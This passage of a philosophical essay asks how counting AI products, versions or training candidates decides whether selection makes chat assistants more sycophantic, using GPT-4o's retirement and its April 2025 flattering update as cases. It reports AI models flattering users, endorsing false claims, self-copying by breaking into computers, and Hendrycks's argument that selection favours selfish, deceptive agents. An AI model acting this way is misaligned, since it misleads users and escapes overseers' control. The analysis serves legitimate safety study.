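OpenAI's lists also name a recommended replacement for most retired models, but the recommendations don't show which model descends from which. The replacement for "chatgpt-4o-latest" was "gpt-5.1-chat-latest", which OpenAI also shut down about five months later, on 23 July. For the May 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o, the replacement was GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship. For the August and November 2024 snapshots, OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna, which belongs to the line that replaces its smallest models. Closely related models got different replacements because OpenAI recommends whatever can do the job at an acceptable price when it writes the list.

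When a business pays to fine-tune GPT-4o, the resulting model is a descendant of GPT-4o. Under OpenAI's rules, the fine-tuned model shuts down on the same scheduled day as the model it came from, even if it still works well. Retirement therefore ends a whole branch of the lineage at once, whereas biological offspring can outlive their parents.

Unlike an extinct species, however, a retired version can come back exactly as it was, as long as somebody keeps its weights. OpenAI withdrew the April 2025 update of GPT-4o by putting the previous version back into service, so within a few days users went from the old version to the new one and back. The restored version had the same weights as the original, so it wasn't a descendant. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its models, which makes their retirement a kind of dormancy. OpenAI's lists give dates for the end of access but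 don't mention whether the files are kept. The company adds that some customers may be able to arrange dedicated computers for a model after its shutdown date, which it could hardly offer if it deleted the weights on that date.

### What users thought they had lost

OpenAI's *What to expect when models change*, a help page for people whose model is no longer available, treats the conversation as what continues from one model to the next. Earlier chats can carry over to the newer model, along with what the user has shared about interests and goals, but "tone or style may change". When GPT-4o left ChatGPT in February 2026, its conversations moved to GPT-5.2, according to ITPro's *OpenAI admits losing access to GPT-4o will feel frustrating for users*. If the individual is the thread of a conversation, as Chalmers holds, then the individuals in those conversations survived the change of model.

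Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 posts under the hashtag #Keep4o from nine days in August 2025, after GPT-5 first replaced GPT-4o. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described dependence on it for work. One user, whose companion was called Rui, wrote: "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." The app and the company were the same, but for this user Rui had depended on the model. A student told Sam Altman that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend".

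When the companion app Soulmate closed, some of its users tried to rebuild their companions on other services. Lai found few such stories among GPT-4o's users, and suggests that people who think a companion is bound to one company's model cannot move it elsewhere and can only ask for the model back.

GPT-4o's weights had changed several times by August 2025 and its knowledge cutoff had moved, but Rui had apparently survived these changes, so the attachment to Rui doesn't show that these users took the individual to be a set of weights. They weren't identifying it by name either. Wu studied a much larger set of 61,846 posts, running to the end of March 2026. Among those that made a specific demand, 42% wanted access to GPT-4o kept or restored, but 21% objected to changes in how it behaved while it was still in service under its own name. One such change was a rule, in force from September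 2025, that could move an emotional conversation to another model halfway through.

Users seem to have identified the model by its manner. Of the posts in Wu's collection that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust or an ongoing relationship, 31% its style of answering, and 28% the lack of any equivalent. Only 11% cited the help it gave them or the history they had built up with it, which is the part OpenAI promises on its help page to carry over. A Japanese user in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), a study of reactions in two languages, wrote that the previous model "felt warmer". A manner can survive small updates and be lost in a large one, which fits the pattern of protest fairly well. But manner has the same problem as any other similarity used as a criterion of identity, because enough small updates could also have replaced Rui with a stranger.

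These posts are evidence only about the people who wrote them. Anyone who uses the hashtag already wants GPT-4o kept, and all of Wu's posts came from 6,270 accounts. The classification is also provisional, because GPT-4o mini sorted the posts and so far only one person has checked how it handled reasons, on a sample of 200. OpenAI said in January 2026 that 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure probably understates the attachment, because by then only paying subscribers could choose the model. Even 0.1% of several hundred million people is several hundred thousand. The reaction wasn't unique to GPT-4o. Blake (2026), in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*, reported similar grief in November 2026, with users calling GPT-6.2 an inferior replacement.

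Only 976 posts in Wu's collection, under 4% of those that made a demand, asked for long-term preservation, such as a fixed snapshot or the release of the weights. This was the right request for someone who wanted Rui back, because the weights of the later GPT-4o, run with the same instructions, would reproduce Rui's manner exactly. No dated snapshot of those weights exists.

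## How the choice of individuals decides what counts as selection

People who grieved for GPT-4o had a particular individual in mind, and the name in ChatGPT's menu was a poor guide to it. Anyone who claims that selection is making chat assistants more flattering also needs individuals, since selection works on the members of a group. In-place updates make such a claim hard to assess, for a reason that takes four steps to state:

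1. Selection is change in a group's make-up that happens because its members differ in ways that affect which ones last or multiply.
2. To work out how the make-up changed, one must decide which members at the end are the same as, or descend from, which members at the start. That takes a rule of individuation.
3. More than one such rule fits an in-place update.
4. So the facts of the update do not settle by themselves whether it was selection.

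### One update, three sums

Suppose three assistants, A, B and C, share a market. Each sometimes endorses a user's false claim instead of correcting it. During the year, A's developer updates A in place, and A gains users.

| Assistant | Share of use before | False claims endorsed before | Share of use after | False claims endorsed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 20% | 60% | 30% |
| B | 30% | 10% | 25% | 10% |
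| C | 20% | 10% | 15% | 10% |
| Average, weighted by use | | 15% | | 22% |

If the individuals are products, the same three exist throughout. If A had stayed at 20%, the new shares alone would have raised the average from 15 to 16, so sorting among products accounts for 1 point of the 7-point rise. A's own change accounts for the other 6, because A now has 60% of use and is 10 points worse (0.6 × 10 = 6). Counted this way, the rise is mostly transformational.

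If each version counts as an individual, there are four individuals. The old version of A fell from 50% of use to none, the new one rose from none to 60%, and B and C fell by 5 percentage points each. No version's rate changed, so all 7 points come from changes in the versions' shares of use (−10 + 18 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 7).

The third count includes versions that users never saw. Suppose A's developer built four candidates, which endorsed false claims 12, 18, 24 and 30% of the time, and released the last one. Their mean is 21%, one point above the old version's rate. A random pick would have raised A's rate by 1 point on average, so the actual pick added 9 more. Since A has 60% of use, choosing among candidates contributed 0.6 × 9 = 5.4 points to the overall rise, and the candidates' higher average contributed 0.6. Users who switched products account for the remaining point, as before. If the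 developer had released the 12% candidate and the shares had moved in the same way, the overall average would have fallen to 11.2%.

Even treating products as the individuals leaves some doubt about how to divide the change between the update and the switching. Price's equation counts A's new users at A's old rate. If those users arrived after the update, they joined an assistant that endorsed 30% of false claims, and it seems more natural to attribute 5 points to the update and 2 to the switching. The disputed point is the extra 10% of use that went to A multiplied by the 10 points by which A had got worse, so it depends on both the switching and the update.

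### Arriving, replacing and being chosen

Even when we count versions, selection does not account for the whole rise. Selection requires that differences among the members caused the change, but the new version of A was not a member at the start, and no growth rate turns 0% into 60%. *Evolution and Natural Selection* quotes the geneticist Hugo de Vries as writing that "in order to be selected, a change must first have been produced". Similarly, if a collector releases a crate of dark moths in a wood, the proportion of dark moths rises at once, although the pale ones are doing no worse than before.

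Price's equation compares each member of the starting group with whatever it is linked to at the end. If the new version of A descends from the old one, the rise again splits into 1 and 6, with the 6 now counted as a difference between parent and offspring. If the new version has no parent in the group, it is an arrival, which the equation in its usual form doesn't cover. Selection can account for nearly all of the rise only if both versions are in use when counting starts. If the new one had 1% of use in a trial and the old one 49%, the average would start at 15.1 and the whole rise of 6.9 would fall in the selection term. The calculation therefore depends on which versions descend from which and when counting starts, as well as on the list of versions.

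A new version can also replace an old one without being selected over it. A developer who released a new version every quarter, whatever the test results, would be following a schedule, much as a restaurant switches from its lunch menu to its dinner menu every evening. One test for selection is whether the old version would have stayed in service if it had done better in the comparison. If so, the difference between the two versions mattered, and the developer selected one of them.

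Selection doesn't require the two versions to compete for anything. Lewontin's conditions don't include Darwin's "struggle for life", and a population can change simply because some members do better than others. But scarcity ties one member's success to another's failure, and a product that can have only one default version is a clear case of scarcity.

Counting by candidate works better here, because the four candidates existed together and the developer kept one. But we can't tell from the figure of 5.4 why the developer kept it. If staff drew lots, the result was luck, and the nearest biological term is drift. If they released whichever candidate users rated highest, they selected for approval and got the false endorsements as a side effect. Sober described a toy that sorts balls only by size, letting them drop through smaller and smaller holes. The smallest balls happen to be green,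 so only green ones reach the bottom. In the same way, it can be true that the developer selected a version that agrees with false claims, even if nobody at the company wanted one.

### What a recount cannot change

Whatever we call A, the same staff released the same weights and the same users switched to it. Redescribing these events can't change their causes, so it may seem absurd that how we count individuals should matter.

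That is correct, but the way we count individuals affects only which effects we call selection. The following figures are the same whichever way we count. If the developer had released nothing and the users had moved anyway, the average would have reached 16. If the developer had released the update and no users had moved, it would have reached 20. If the users had moved and the developer had picked a candidate at random, it would have reached 16.6 on average.

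The four-step argument suggests that two people who accept all three figures but disagree about whether A's update was selection are disagreeing only about the word "selection". They can settle this by each saying what they count as an individual. Whether users would have moved to A without the update is a question of fact, so no choice of individuals will resolve a disagreement about it.

How strange this seems depends partly on what selection is. Sober compared it to a force in Newton's mechanics, one of several, along with mutation, migration and drift, that act on a population and add up. There should then be one right answer to how much selection took place, and it is awkward to get 1, 5.4 and 7 from the same year. (Someone who holds this view could reply that different forces act on products and on candidates, and that each figure measures a different one.)

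Matthen and Ariew (2002), in *Two Ways of Thinking about Fitness and Natural Selection*, reject the comparison and treat selection as a statistical trend. The fitness that population geneticists calculate measures how fast a type is expected to spread. It doesn't cause the spread, just as an investment's expected rate of return doesn't cause the investment to grow. They also argue that Newtonian forces act separately, so that their combined effect is the sum of their individual effects, and that the factors in evolution don't combine this way. The factors in the example don't either, since the update alone would have added 5 points and the switching alone 1, but together they added 7. If selection is a trend in a population, we can expect a different list of members to give a different figure.

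### Why an individual has its traits

Sober's classroom example started a long dispute over whether selection explains any individual's traits, and the dispute is relevant to AI updates. Sober claims that selection doesn't explain them. *What Selection Can and Cannot Explain* (2022) states his claim precisely: selection cannot explain why an individual has the traits it does "rather than the very same individual having different traits".

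The philosopher Karen Neander replied in 1995 that selection is cumulative, so earlier rounds affect which traits can appear in later ones. *Evolution and Natural Selection* illustrates this with the eye. Suppose one last mutation would complete an eye, but only in animals that already have a certain set of genes. While those animals are rare, the mutation will almost never occur in one of them. If selection makes them common, it has many more chances to do so. Selection therefore helps explain how eyes came to exist, as well as how they spread.

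Sober's defenders can accept this and still deny that selection explains why a particular animal has eyes. *The Negative View of Natural Selection* criticizes an argument on Neander's side that past selection helps explain why someone has thumbs because it helps explain why their ancestors reproduced, and therefore why they exist. By the same reasoning, if the ancestors had benefited from having an appendix, that benefit would help explain the thumbs, so explaining why somebody exists is evidently different from explaining their traits.

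Helgeson argues in *There Is No Asymmetry of Identity Assumptions in the Debate over Selection* that either answer to Sober's question needs a theory of which individual in an imagined situation would be the same as the actual one. This is hard to settle for people and easier for assistants, though the answer for versions differs from the answer for products.

The version of A that endorses 30% of false claims got that rate from training, and choosing it from among the four candidates did not change it. If a version is a fixed set of weights, that version could hardly have had a rate of 12% under the same instructions, since weights that behaved so differently would be another version. Sober's verdict therefore holds for versions. The developer's choice explains why a version with this rate is in service, but not why that version has the rate.

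Product A, however, could have endorsed 12% of false claims, because the developer could have released the 12% candidate under A's name. The choice among candidates therefore explains why A endorses 30%. This doesn't contradict Sober, who was writing about selection among the individuals that have the trait. Here the developer selected among candidates, and the product has the trait. In the same way, selection among a patient's immune cells can explain why the patient is immune.

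Neander's point matters when a developer builds the next version from the last winner. The four candidates scored 8 and 2 points below the old version and 4 and 10 points above it. Suppose a second round produces the same spread around its starting point. If the developer starts from the winner at 30%, the new candidates score 22%, 28%, 34% and 40%. If the developer had started from the 12% candidate, they would have scored 4%, 10%, 16% and 22%. A version that endorses 40% of false claims can appear in the second round only because the developer chose the 30% candidate in the first.

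This makes it harder to separate the effects of choosing and producing candidates over several rounds. In the second round, the candidates' average is 31 instead of 13. Anyone who does the calculation for that round alone would attribute the high average to how the developer produced the candidates, although it mostly results from earlier selection. If the developer goes back to the base model each time, the earlier choice has no such effect, unless staff keep the data or reward signals that produced the winner.

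### Clear and marginal cases

Several rules can fit the same update without suiting every purpose equally well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* (2005) separates four questions that biologists have asked about "the unit of selection": what interacts as a whole with its surroundings, what passes on its structure, what acquires adaptations, and what benefits in the long run. For assistants, the answers could easily differ. Users interact with a product, the developer copies weights or training recipes, and the benefits may go mostly to the company.

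Godfrey-Smith once accepted a two-part version of this scheme but now thinks it is a mistake. In his view, evolution by natural selection needs only Lewontin's conditions, and the remaining question is how fully a population meets them. In a 2009 book, he distinguished paradigmatic, or clear, Darwinian populations from marginal ones. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, use this distinction to assess AI.

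In a clear case of selection, parents copy themselves faithfully but not perfectly, and individuals vary in many small ways. A small change in a trait usually makes a small difference to success, and success depends mainly on the individual's own features, not on luck or position. Most computer viruses are marginal cases because they copy themselves without varying. Empires are also marginal because they can grow at one another's expense without clearly reproducing. The table applies these tests to the three counts.

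| Test | Products | Versions | Candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do different ones exist together? | Yes, but often only a few | Within one product, mainly during trials | Yes, before release |
| How do traits carry over? | The product lasts, and rivals copy its ideas | Further training, or a reused recipe | The winner may be the start of the next round |
| How large are the changes? | Anything from an edited prompt to a new model | Anything from light retraining to a new base model | Often small, if staff are adjusting one recipe |
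| What does success depend on? | Quality, price, habit and which app comes installed | The developer's decision to switch | Test scores and the judgement of staff |

None of the three is close to a clear case of selection. Candidates come closest on variation and comparison, but they don't reproduce. Staff keep one and may build others from it. Products do compete, but three assistants are a tiny population, and one can gain users because a phone maker installs it. Boudry and Friederich add that AI developers borrow freely from one another. When a method spreads between companies, their lines of descent mix, which makes it harder to attribute success to any one lineage.

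### Whether selection is shaping AI

The best-known argument that selection will favour selfish AIs comes from Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) claims that AI agents will meet Lewontin's conditions, and argues that competition between companies and between armies will then favour agents with fewer scruples. An agent whose rule is "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one that never breaks it, so it will tend to perform better. He therefore expects the most influential AIs to be selfish, meaning that they behave in ways that spread their own information at others' expense, whether or not they have any intentions.

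He counts individuals in two ways in one of his examples. Web browsers, he writes, evolve every week as their makers patch bugs, and browsers that fail to keep up die out, as Internet Explorer did. The weekly patches change a product that lasts, whereas Internet Explorer's decline was sorting among products, because its users left for rivals. Microsoft then moved to Edge, a browser built on the same technology as Google's Chrome. Microsoft had replaced one of its products with another if we count browsers by name, but part of Chrome's lineage had taken its rival's place if we count them by descent.

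Hendrycks can treat both as evolution because his condition for inheritance is only that each iteration resemble the one before. It doesn't require copying or reproduction. This test seems too easy, because anything that changes slowly passes it, including Lewontin's stars. His argument therefore depends on the other two conditions, variation and unequal success, and a single product with one version at a time can't meet either.

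The count also affects how fast AI evolves. Hendrycks points out that evolution's speed depends on the number of generations, and millions or billions of AI generations could fit into a human lifetime. An assistant updated monthly goes through 12 generations a year if each version is an individual, but none if the whole product is one individual.

What Hendrycks worries about can happen without selection, however. Suppose the developers of A, B and C all fear losing users, and each makes its assistant 10 points more willing to endorse false claims. If no users move, the average rises by 10 points and the selection term for products is zero, although competition caused the whole rise. Hendrycks describes companies that imitated TikTok by pushing short, addictive clips at their users. So evidence that market shares barely moved doesn't show that competition was harmless.

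Boudry and Friederich grant that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions. They object that Hendrycks begins with this broad sense of selection and then draws conclusions that follow only for blind selection, in which nobody chooses which variants reproduce. Dog breeders also select, and many have produced meek and obedient animals by killing aggressive ones or preventing them from breeding. Boudry and Friederich point out that GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making slightly altered copies of itself. They call AI systems domesticated, but they don't mean safe, since people have also bred dogs to fight.

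In the three-assistant example, the developer's choice among candidates accounts for 5.4 points of the rise and users' switching for only 1. This supports the view that the developer is in charge, as a breeder is. But users' preferences may have guided the developer's choice, in which case much of the market's influence came before release. The two figures therefore don't separate the developer's influence from the market's.

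Drexler (2025), in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, reaches a view similar to Boudry and Friederich's with a different argument. He argues that selection in AI development acts on parameters (the weights), designs and training procedures, not on whole systems that must survive. He adds that training differs from natural selection because even a failed intermediate state informs the next adjustment, whereas an organism that dies young contributes nothing. This is a good reason to describe a single training run as transformation, but it is less persuasive about what happens after training, because a developer who releases one candidate and discards three has selected among whole versions. Drexler later mentions "choosing systems for human utility". His stronger claim is that developers choose for usefulness, which gives a system no general drive to preserve itself.

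In *Evolvable AI*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. They don't claim that AI has already reached the ecosystem scenario, but they argue that selection acts at several stages. For example, a company may select for docility, after which online platforms select for engagement and criminals select for skill at attack.

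A trait can therefore become less common at one stage and still become more common overall. If a company's testing halves the ratio of pushy versions to docile ones, and the people who copy and adapt those versions then triple it, the ratio ends up at 1.5 times its starting value. This requires the versions to exist side by side, as they do when a developer publishes its weights and anyone can copy them. When a company runs one version of its assistant on its own computers, users have much less to choose from. Counting by version therefore suits models with published weights better than it suits ChatGPT.

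Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that people can still be the selectors when there are many of them and no central plan. Thousands of farmers and dog owners bred animals this way, and their differing tastes produced many kinds of dog. Boudry adds that a platform that selects for engagement may do harm, but people chose that criterion. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, answer that even breeders can go wrong, because they will have to judge complex systems by their behaviour, and behavioural tests can miss rare but catastrophic failures. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or by breaking into other computers.

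Self-copying is alarming for other reasons, but it isn't yet selection. A thousand identical copies are one individual if we count versions. Even if we count each copy as an individual, their weights don't differ, so selection can't act on them. The copies would have to acquire lasting differences, perhaps through further training or stored instructions, that affect which of them spread. Müller and colleagues agree that the self-copying so far did not result from evolution, but argue that it makes evolution possible.

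In a later reply, *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry argues that a deployed language model has no stake in deceiving anyone, because its future spread doesn't depend on whether it succeeds. This is plausible for a single conversation, which doesn't change the weights, but doubtful for versions. If a developer keeps the version users prefer, a version that misleads them in ways they like is more likely to stay in service and become the basis for the next one. This can happen without the version wanting anything, so it doesn't undermine Boudry's main point that intelligence doesn't automatically bring evolved drives.

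Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* presents every new model as adding to the variation that natural selection uses up. This is true of a model that joins others on the market, but an in-place update removes one version as it adds another, so it may not increase variety. The update to A did increase the variety among products, because it moved A's rate further from those of B and C. If A's rate had instead gone from 20% to 10%, all three assistants would have had the same rate, and users could not have chosen between them on that basis.

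Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, avoid much of this confusion by fixing the members first. Their model follows lineages whose individuals choose between two actions. Each generation, one action succeeds and everyone who chose the other leaves no offspring. If the first action succeeds 70% of the time, the lineage that grows fastest in the long run is the one in which 70% of individuals choose it, because a lineage that always chose it would die out the first time it failed. A lineage split 50–50 falls behind the best one at an average rate of

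0.7 × ln(0.7 ÷ 0.5) + 0.3 × ln(0.3 ÷ 0.5) ≈ 0.082

or about 8% per generation. If the best lineage starts with 1% of the population and the 50–50 lineage with the rest, it takes about 56 generations on average to reach half.

Lo and Zhao call this Darwinian change. Behaviours stay fixed and their shares shift, as happens when versions are the individuals. In Lamarckian change, individuals also learn and pass on what they learned, so a lineage can improve without a rare type having to spread. This resembles a product that changes through updates. In agent-directed change, each individual also generates several variants of itself and keeps the best, much as a developer does with candidates. Lo and Zhao prove that, when learning is effective enough, agent-directed change is the fastest and Darwinian change is the slowest.

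They also prove that if the evaluation rewards the wrong thing, generating more variants only brings the population to the wrong behaviour sooner. If A's developer used a test that rewarded approval at the expense of truth, testing 40 candidates instead of 4 would probably make matters worse. Someone who wants to prevent that has to examine the candidates and the test, most of which outsiders never see. An economist who wants to know whether users reward flattery needs to count products instead, and an engineer tracing a fault needs to know which version was running.

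Regulators may need more than one count. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that governments can't act on the difference between breeders and ecosystems until someone makes it measurable. They propose an assessment that covers both the model and the whole system around it. Regulators setting a numerical threshold would have to specify what to count. A developer that updates one assistant every month, choosing from four candidates each time, produces one product, 12 versions or 48 candidates in a year.

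## The April 2025 update of GPT-4o, counted three ways

Outsiders seldom learn which candidates a developer built, or why it released one and not another. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o is an exception because it failed publicly. The new version flattered people so heavily that OpenAI withdrew it within days and then explained how it had come to approve it. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation reprinted by the Khaleej Times, adds what employees remembered, drawing on interviews with more than 40 current and former staff. The two accounts disagree in places, but together they cover the product, its versions and the candidates.

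### From many candidates to a rollback

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model at the time. For the April update, engineers built many versions with slightly different recipes, hoping to make the model better at science and coding and to improve vaguer qualities such as intuition. Staff kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety, and tried them on some users in A/B tests. The best performer became known inside the company as HH. Four employees said that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. By then, the share of people who returned each day or week had become an important measure for the team that ran ChatGPT.

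HH also had to pass what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to a model at length and judge how it comes across. The Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH felt off because it tried too hard to keep conversations going and its praise was excessive. According to three employees, the team set up a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy, the usual term in AI research for telling people what they want to hear.

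OpenAI described a vaguer warning, writing that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy but that some had said the model "felt" slightly off. Both accounts could be accurate if the formal test reports were milder than the talk on Slack, but OpenAI had an obvious interest in remembering the warning as vague. It does concede the main point, that it had to choose between its testers' doubts and its users' approval and went with its users.

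OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Complaints started at once. When someone asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Another user told ChatGPT that it had become sycophantic, and it complimented the user's self-awareness. OpenAI later wrote that the model had also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

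Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt. *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025) shows that the old prompt told the model to "match the user's vibe", while the new one told it to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". OpenAI later confirmed that the old phrase had not caused the problem, and other observers said it had been there for much longer. The update had also brought new weights, as Interconnects pointed out, so a new prompt could only be a stopgap.

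On Monday 28 April, OpenAI began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. Free users got it first. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reported Sam Altman's announcement that paying users would get it later on Tuesday. For some hours, then, paying users could still be using the version that OpenAI had already withdrawn from free users.

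### Which version came back

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI went back to a version from late March, known internally as GG. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, instead identifies the restored version as the snapshot of 20 November 2024.

GG is much more likely. OpenAI wrote that it had restored the "previous" version, and its log dates the update before April's to 27 March. Employees also said OpenAI stopped at GG because it didn't want to lose its gains in maths, science and coding. Going back to the November version would have removed those gains from ChatGPT, along with the newer knowledge added in January. The article gives no source for its claim. The November version was the newest GPT-4o snapshot with a date in its name, so the writer may have assumed it was the most recent earlier version.

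GG had a milder form of the same fault. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the model "too sycophant-y and annoying", and GG was one of them. eWeek also traced the problem to the March update. CTV News' *ChatGPT update pulled for overly supportive behaviour* quotes a user who noticed the change in late March, when ChatGPT, which had been neutral and informative, began to talk "like a youth pastor trying to act cool with the kids".

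These two versions were part of a longer series. The table lists the changes to GPT-4o under its own name from August 2024 to May 2025, leaving out trial features such as canvas.

| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| 12 August 2024 | A version that users tended to prefer in experiments |
| 3 September 2024 | Better use of uploaded files; better at updating its memory of the user |
| 20 November 2024 | More natural writing; more thorough answers about files |
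| 29 January 2025 | Newer knowledge; better at images and maths; more emoji |
| 27 March 2025 (GG) | Cleaner code; follows detailed instructions better; fewer emoji |
| 25 April 2025 (HH) | Saves memories at better moments; better at science and maths; "more proactive" |
| 27 April 2025 | New system prompt, to curb the flattery |
| 28–29 April 2025 | GG restored |
| 12 May 2025 | New system instructions, so that requests for pictures reach the image generator |

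OpenAI's model log includes all of these changes except the prompt change of 27 April, which was probably the most urgent. Up to 25 April, the log has six candidates for the five "major" updates that OpenAI counted, and the company didn't specify which five it meant.

### The three counts

| | By product | By version | By candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The individuals | GPT-4o | GG and HH | HH and the rival candidates |
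| What varied | Its manner, from week to week | Flattery, and skill at science and coding | The training recipe, and whatever followed from it |
| What carried over | Name, users, saved memories | Parts of the recipe, and possibly weights | A shared starting point, most likely |
| What was selected | Nothing | HH over GG, then GG over HH | HH |
| Who selected | Nobody | OpenAI's managers, guided by test users and later by complaints | Staff and test users, with managers deciding |

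Counted by product, GPT-4o became more flattering and then less so, but only its weights returned to their earlier state. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator had extracted the new, stricter system prompt after the rollback, so the old weights were apparently running under new instructions. HH had also changed the point at which ChatGPT saved memories about its users, and any notes it saved over that weekend presumably stayed in their accounts after the rollback.

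If we count by version, selection occurred twice. OpenAI hasn't published flattery rates for the two versions, so suppose that GG flattered users in 10% of its answers and HH in 34%, and that HH handled 1% of use during the A/B test. The average flattery rate during the test was then 10.24%. It rose to 34% when HH took over and fell to 10% when GG returned. Neither version changed, so the selection term in Price's equation accounts for both the rise and the fall. Yet someone who compared the Wednesday before the release with the Wednesday after the rollback would find almost no change, and might conclude that no selection had occurred that week.

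OpenAI made the two choices for different reasons. It chose HH after a comparison in which users rated answers and came back the next day. It chose GG after loud public complaints and two days of watching early usage and feedback. The two kinds of evidence may reflect different people's tastes. The complaints came from OpenAI's most vocal users, who may have been a small share of the total, and OpenAI has not published whether the average user ever turned against HH. People may also enjoy compliments at first and tire of them within days. OpenAI leaned toward this second explanation in its first statement on the affair, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, where it wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

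Counting by candidate gives the most stages. Tests of intelligence and safety cut many candidates to a handful, but none of those tests measured sycophancy. Test users then favoured HH among the remaining candidates, and its flattery probably helped. At the last stage, the Model Behavior team had doubts that could have stopped HH, but managers overruled the team.

### Whether the returning GG was the same individual

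GG was out of general use for about three days. If we count by weights, the version that came back was the same individual, because OpenAI presumably restored the original file.

The gap is less of a problem than it looks. Hodgson and Knudsen (2006), in *The Nature and Units of Social Selection*, an analysis of how firms and customs evolve, assume that particular things "do not reappear after they have gone extinct". GG did reappear, but it had only left service and still existed. It was the same individual when it returned, just as a footballer is the same player after three matches on the bench.

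The product had no gap, since people could use GPT-4o throughout the weekend. On 2 May, OpenAI promised to test its models for sycophancy before release. If that added a commitment to GPT-4o's trustworthiness profile, then by Ferrario's criterion the product became a new individual in May, several days after OpenAI restored its old weights and without any change in how it behaved.

### What made the model flatter, and what got it released

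Two causes are easy to run together here. Training produced a version that flattered people, and testing led OpenAI to release it.

OpenAI's explanation centres on a new reward signal. For the April update, the company used the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give ChatGPT's answers to help decide which answers the model should learn to give. Users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the new signal, together with other changes to memory and training data, weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it alone. Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a similar but simpler explanation, reporting that staff found training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

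It isn't clear how new this was. In its first statement, OpenAI listed thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback among the signals it ordinarily uses to shape its models. Three days later, it said the April update had added a reward based on that feedback. Perhaps it had already used the feedback in some weaker way.

Without the new signal, HH as we know it would not have existed. ChatGPT would probably still have flattered people somewhat, since GG already did and an A/B test that counts approval would still have favoured the most agreeable candidate.

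Without the good A/B results, HH would have existed but might never have been released. OpenAI wrote that it launched the model because the people who tried it had responded well. If those users had disliked HH, it is hard to imagine the managers releasing it anyway. It is harder to guess what would have happened with no A/B test at all, since HH had also done well on the other tests.

How much training and the choice of HH each contributed to the rise depends on how often the rejected candidates flattered users. Suppose again that GG flattered users in 10% of answers and HH in 34%, and that there were five finalists. If all five had the new signal, their rates might have been 26, 28, 30, 32 and 34%. The average is 30%, so training accounts for 20 points of the 24-point rise and the choice of HH for 4. But if only HH had the new signal and the other four stayed at 10%, the average is 14.8%,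 so training accounts for 4.8 points and the choice for 19.2. Users would have met the same HH in both cases, but OpenAI could tell which is closer to the truth by running its tests on the rejected candidates, if it kept them. It hasn't published anything about them.

The two causes also share a source, which helps to explain why the tests didn't catch the problem. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. A model that has learned to earn thumbs-up ratings will tend to do well on a test that counts them. The test users' approval was therefore weak evidence that HH was good for them, and the Model Behavior team's judgement was the more independent check.

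### Whether a manager's choice is selection

One could object that none of this was selection, because some managers made a decision in a meeting, whereas natural selection happens without anyone deciding.

Breeding does involve decisions, and Darwin used breeders' choices to illustrate natural selection. Hodgson and Knudsen argue that the scientific meaning of selection doesn't exclude choice. Following Price, they define selection as a process that turns an earlier set of things into a later one, in which how common each thing becomes depends on its properties and surroundings. Firms go bankrupt partly because of their managers' decisions, although no one person may have decided which firms would survive. When one person or group does decide, people sometimes call it artificial selection. The economist John Commons treated that as the opposite of Darwinian selection, but Hodgson and Knudsen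 think he was mistaken. Hodgson (2002), in *Darwinism in economics*, had already answered the related objection that Darwinism leaves no room for human intentions.

They do require that differences among the members cause the outcome, as when a wolverine kills the slowest reindeer in a herd because they are easiest to catch. The release of HH meets that condition, because users' approval of its answers determined the choice to release it.

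This doesn't fully answer the objection. Hodgson and Knudsen discuss only things that replicate, such as habits, and things that carry them, such as firms. They leave selection among artefacts like pottery and books to later work, although Price's definition covers it. HH is arguably closer to a pot than to a firm. And unlike a wolverine, OpenAI's managers could examine their reasons beforehand, and they had colleagues telling them to think again. Even if the release counts as selection, it was still their decision, and OpenAI itself called it "the wrong call".

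### Whether anything accumulated

A different objection is that one choice among a handful of candidates is far from evolution, in which many rounds build on one another. Hodgson and Knudsen distinguish two forms of selection. In subset selection, some members of a set survive and the rest do not, so each round leaves less variety until one member or none remains. In generative selection, the survivors also produce imperfect copies, so each round brings new variety and the process can go on indefinitely.

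Taken by itself, the April episode was subset selection. OpenAI narrowed many candidates to a handful and then to one. Choosing among them could not produce a version better than the best candidate, and more variety had to come from the engineers.

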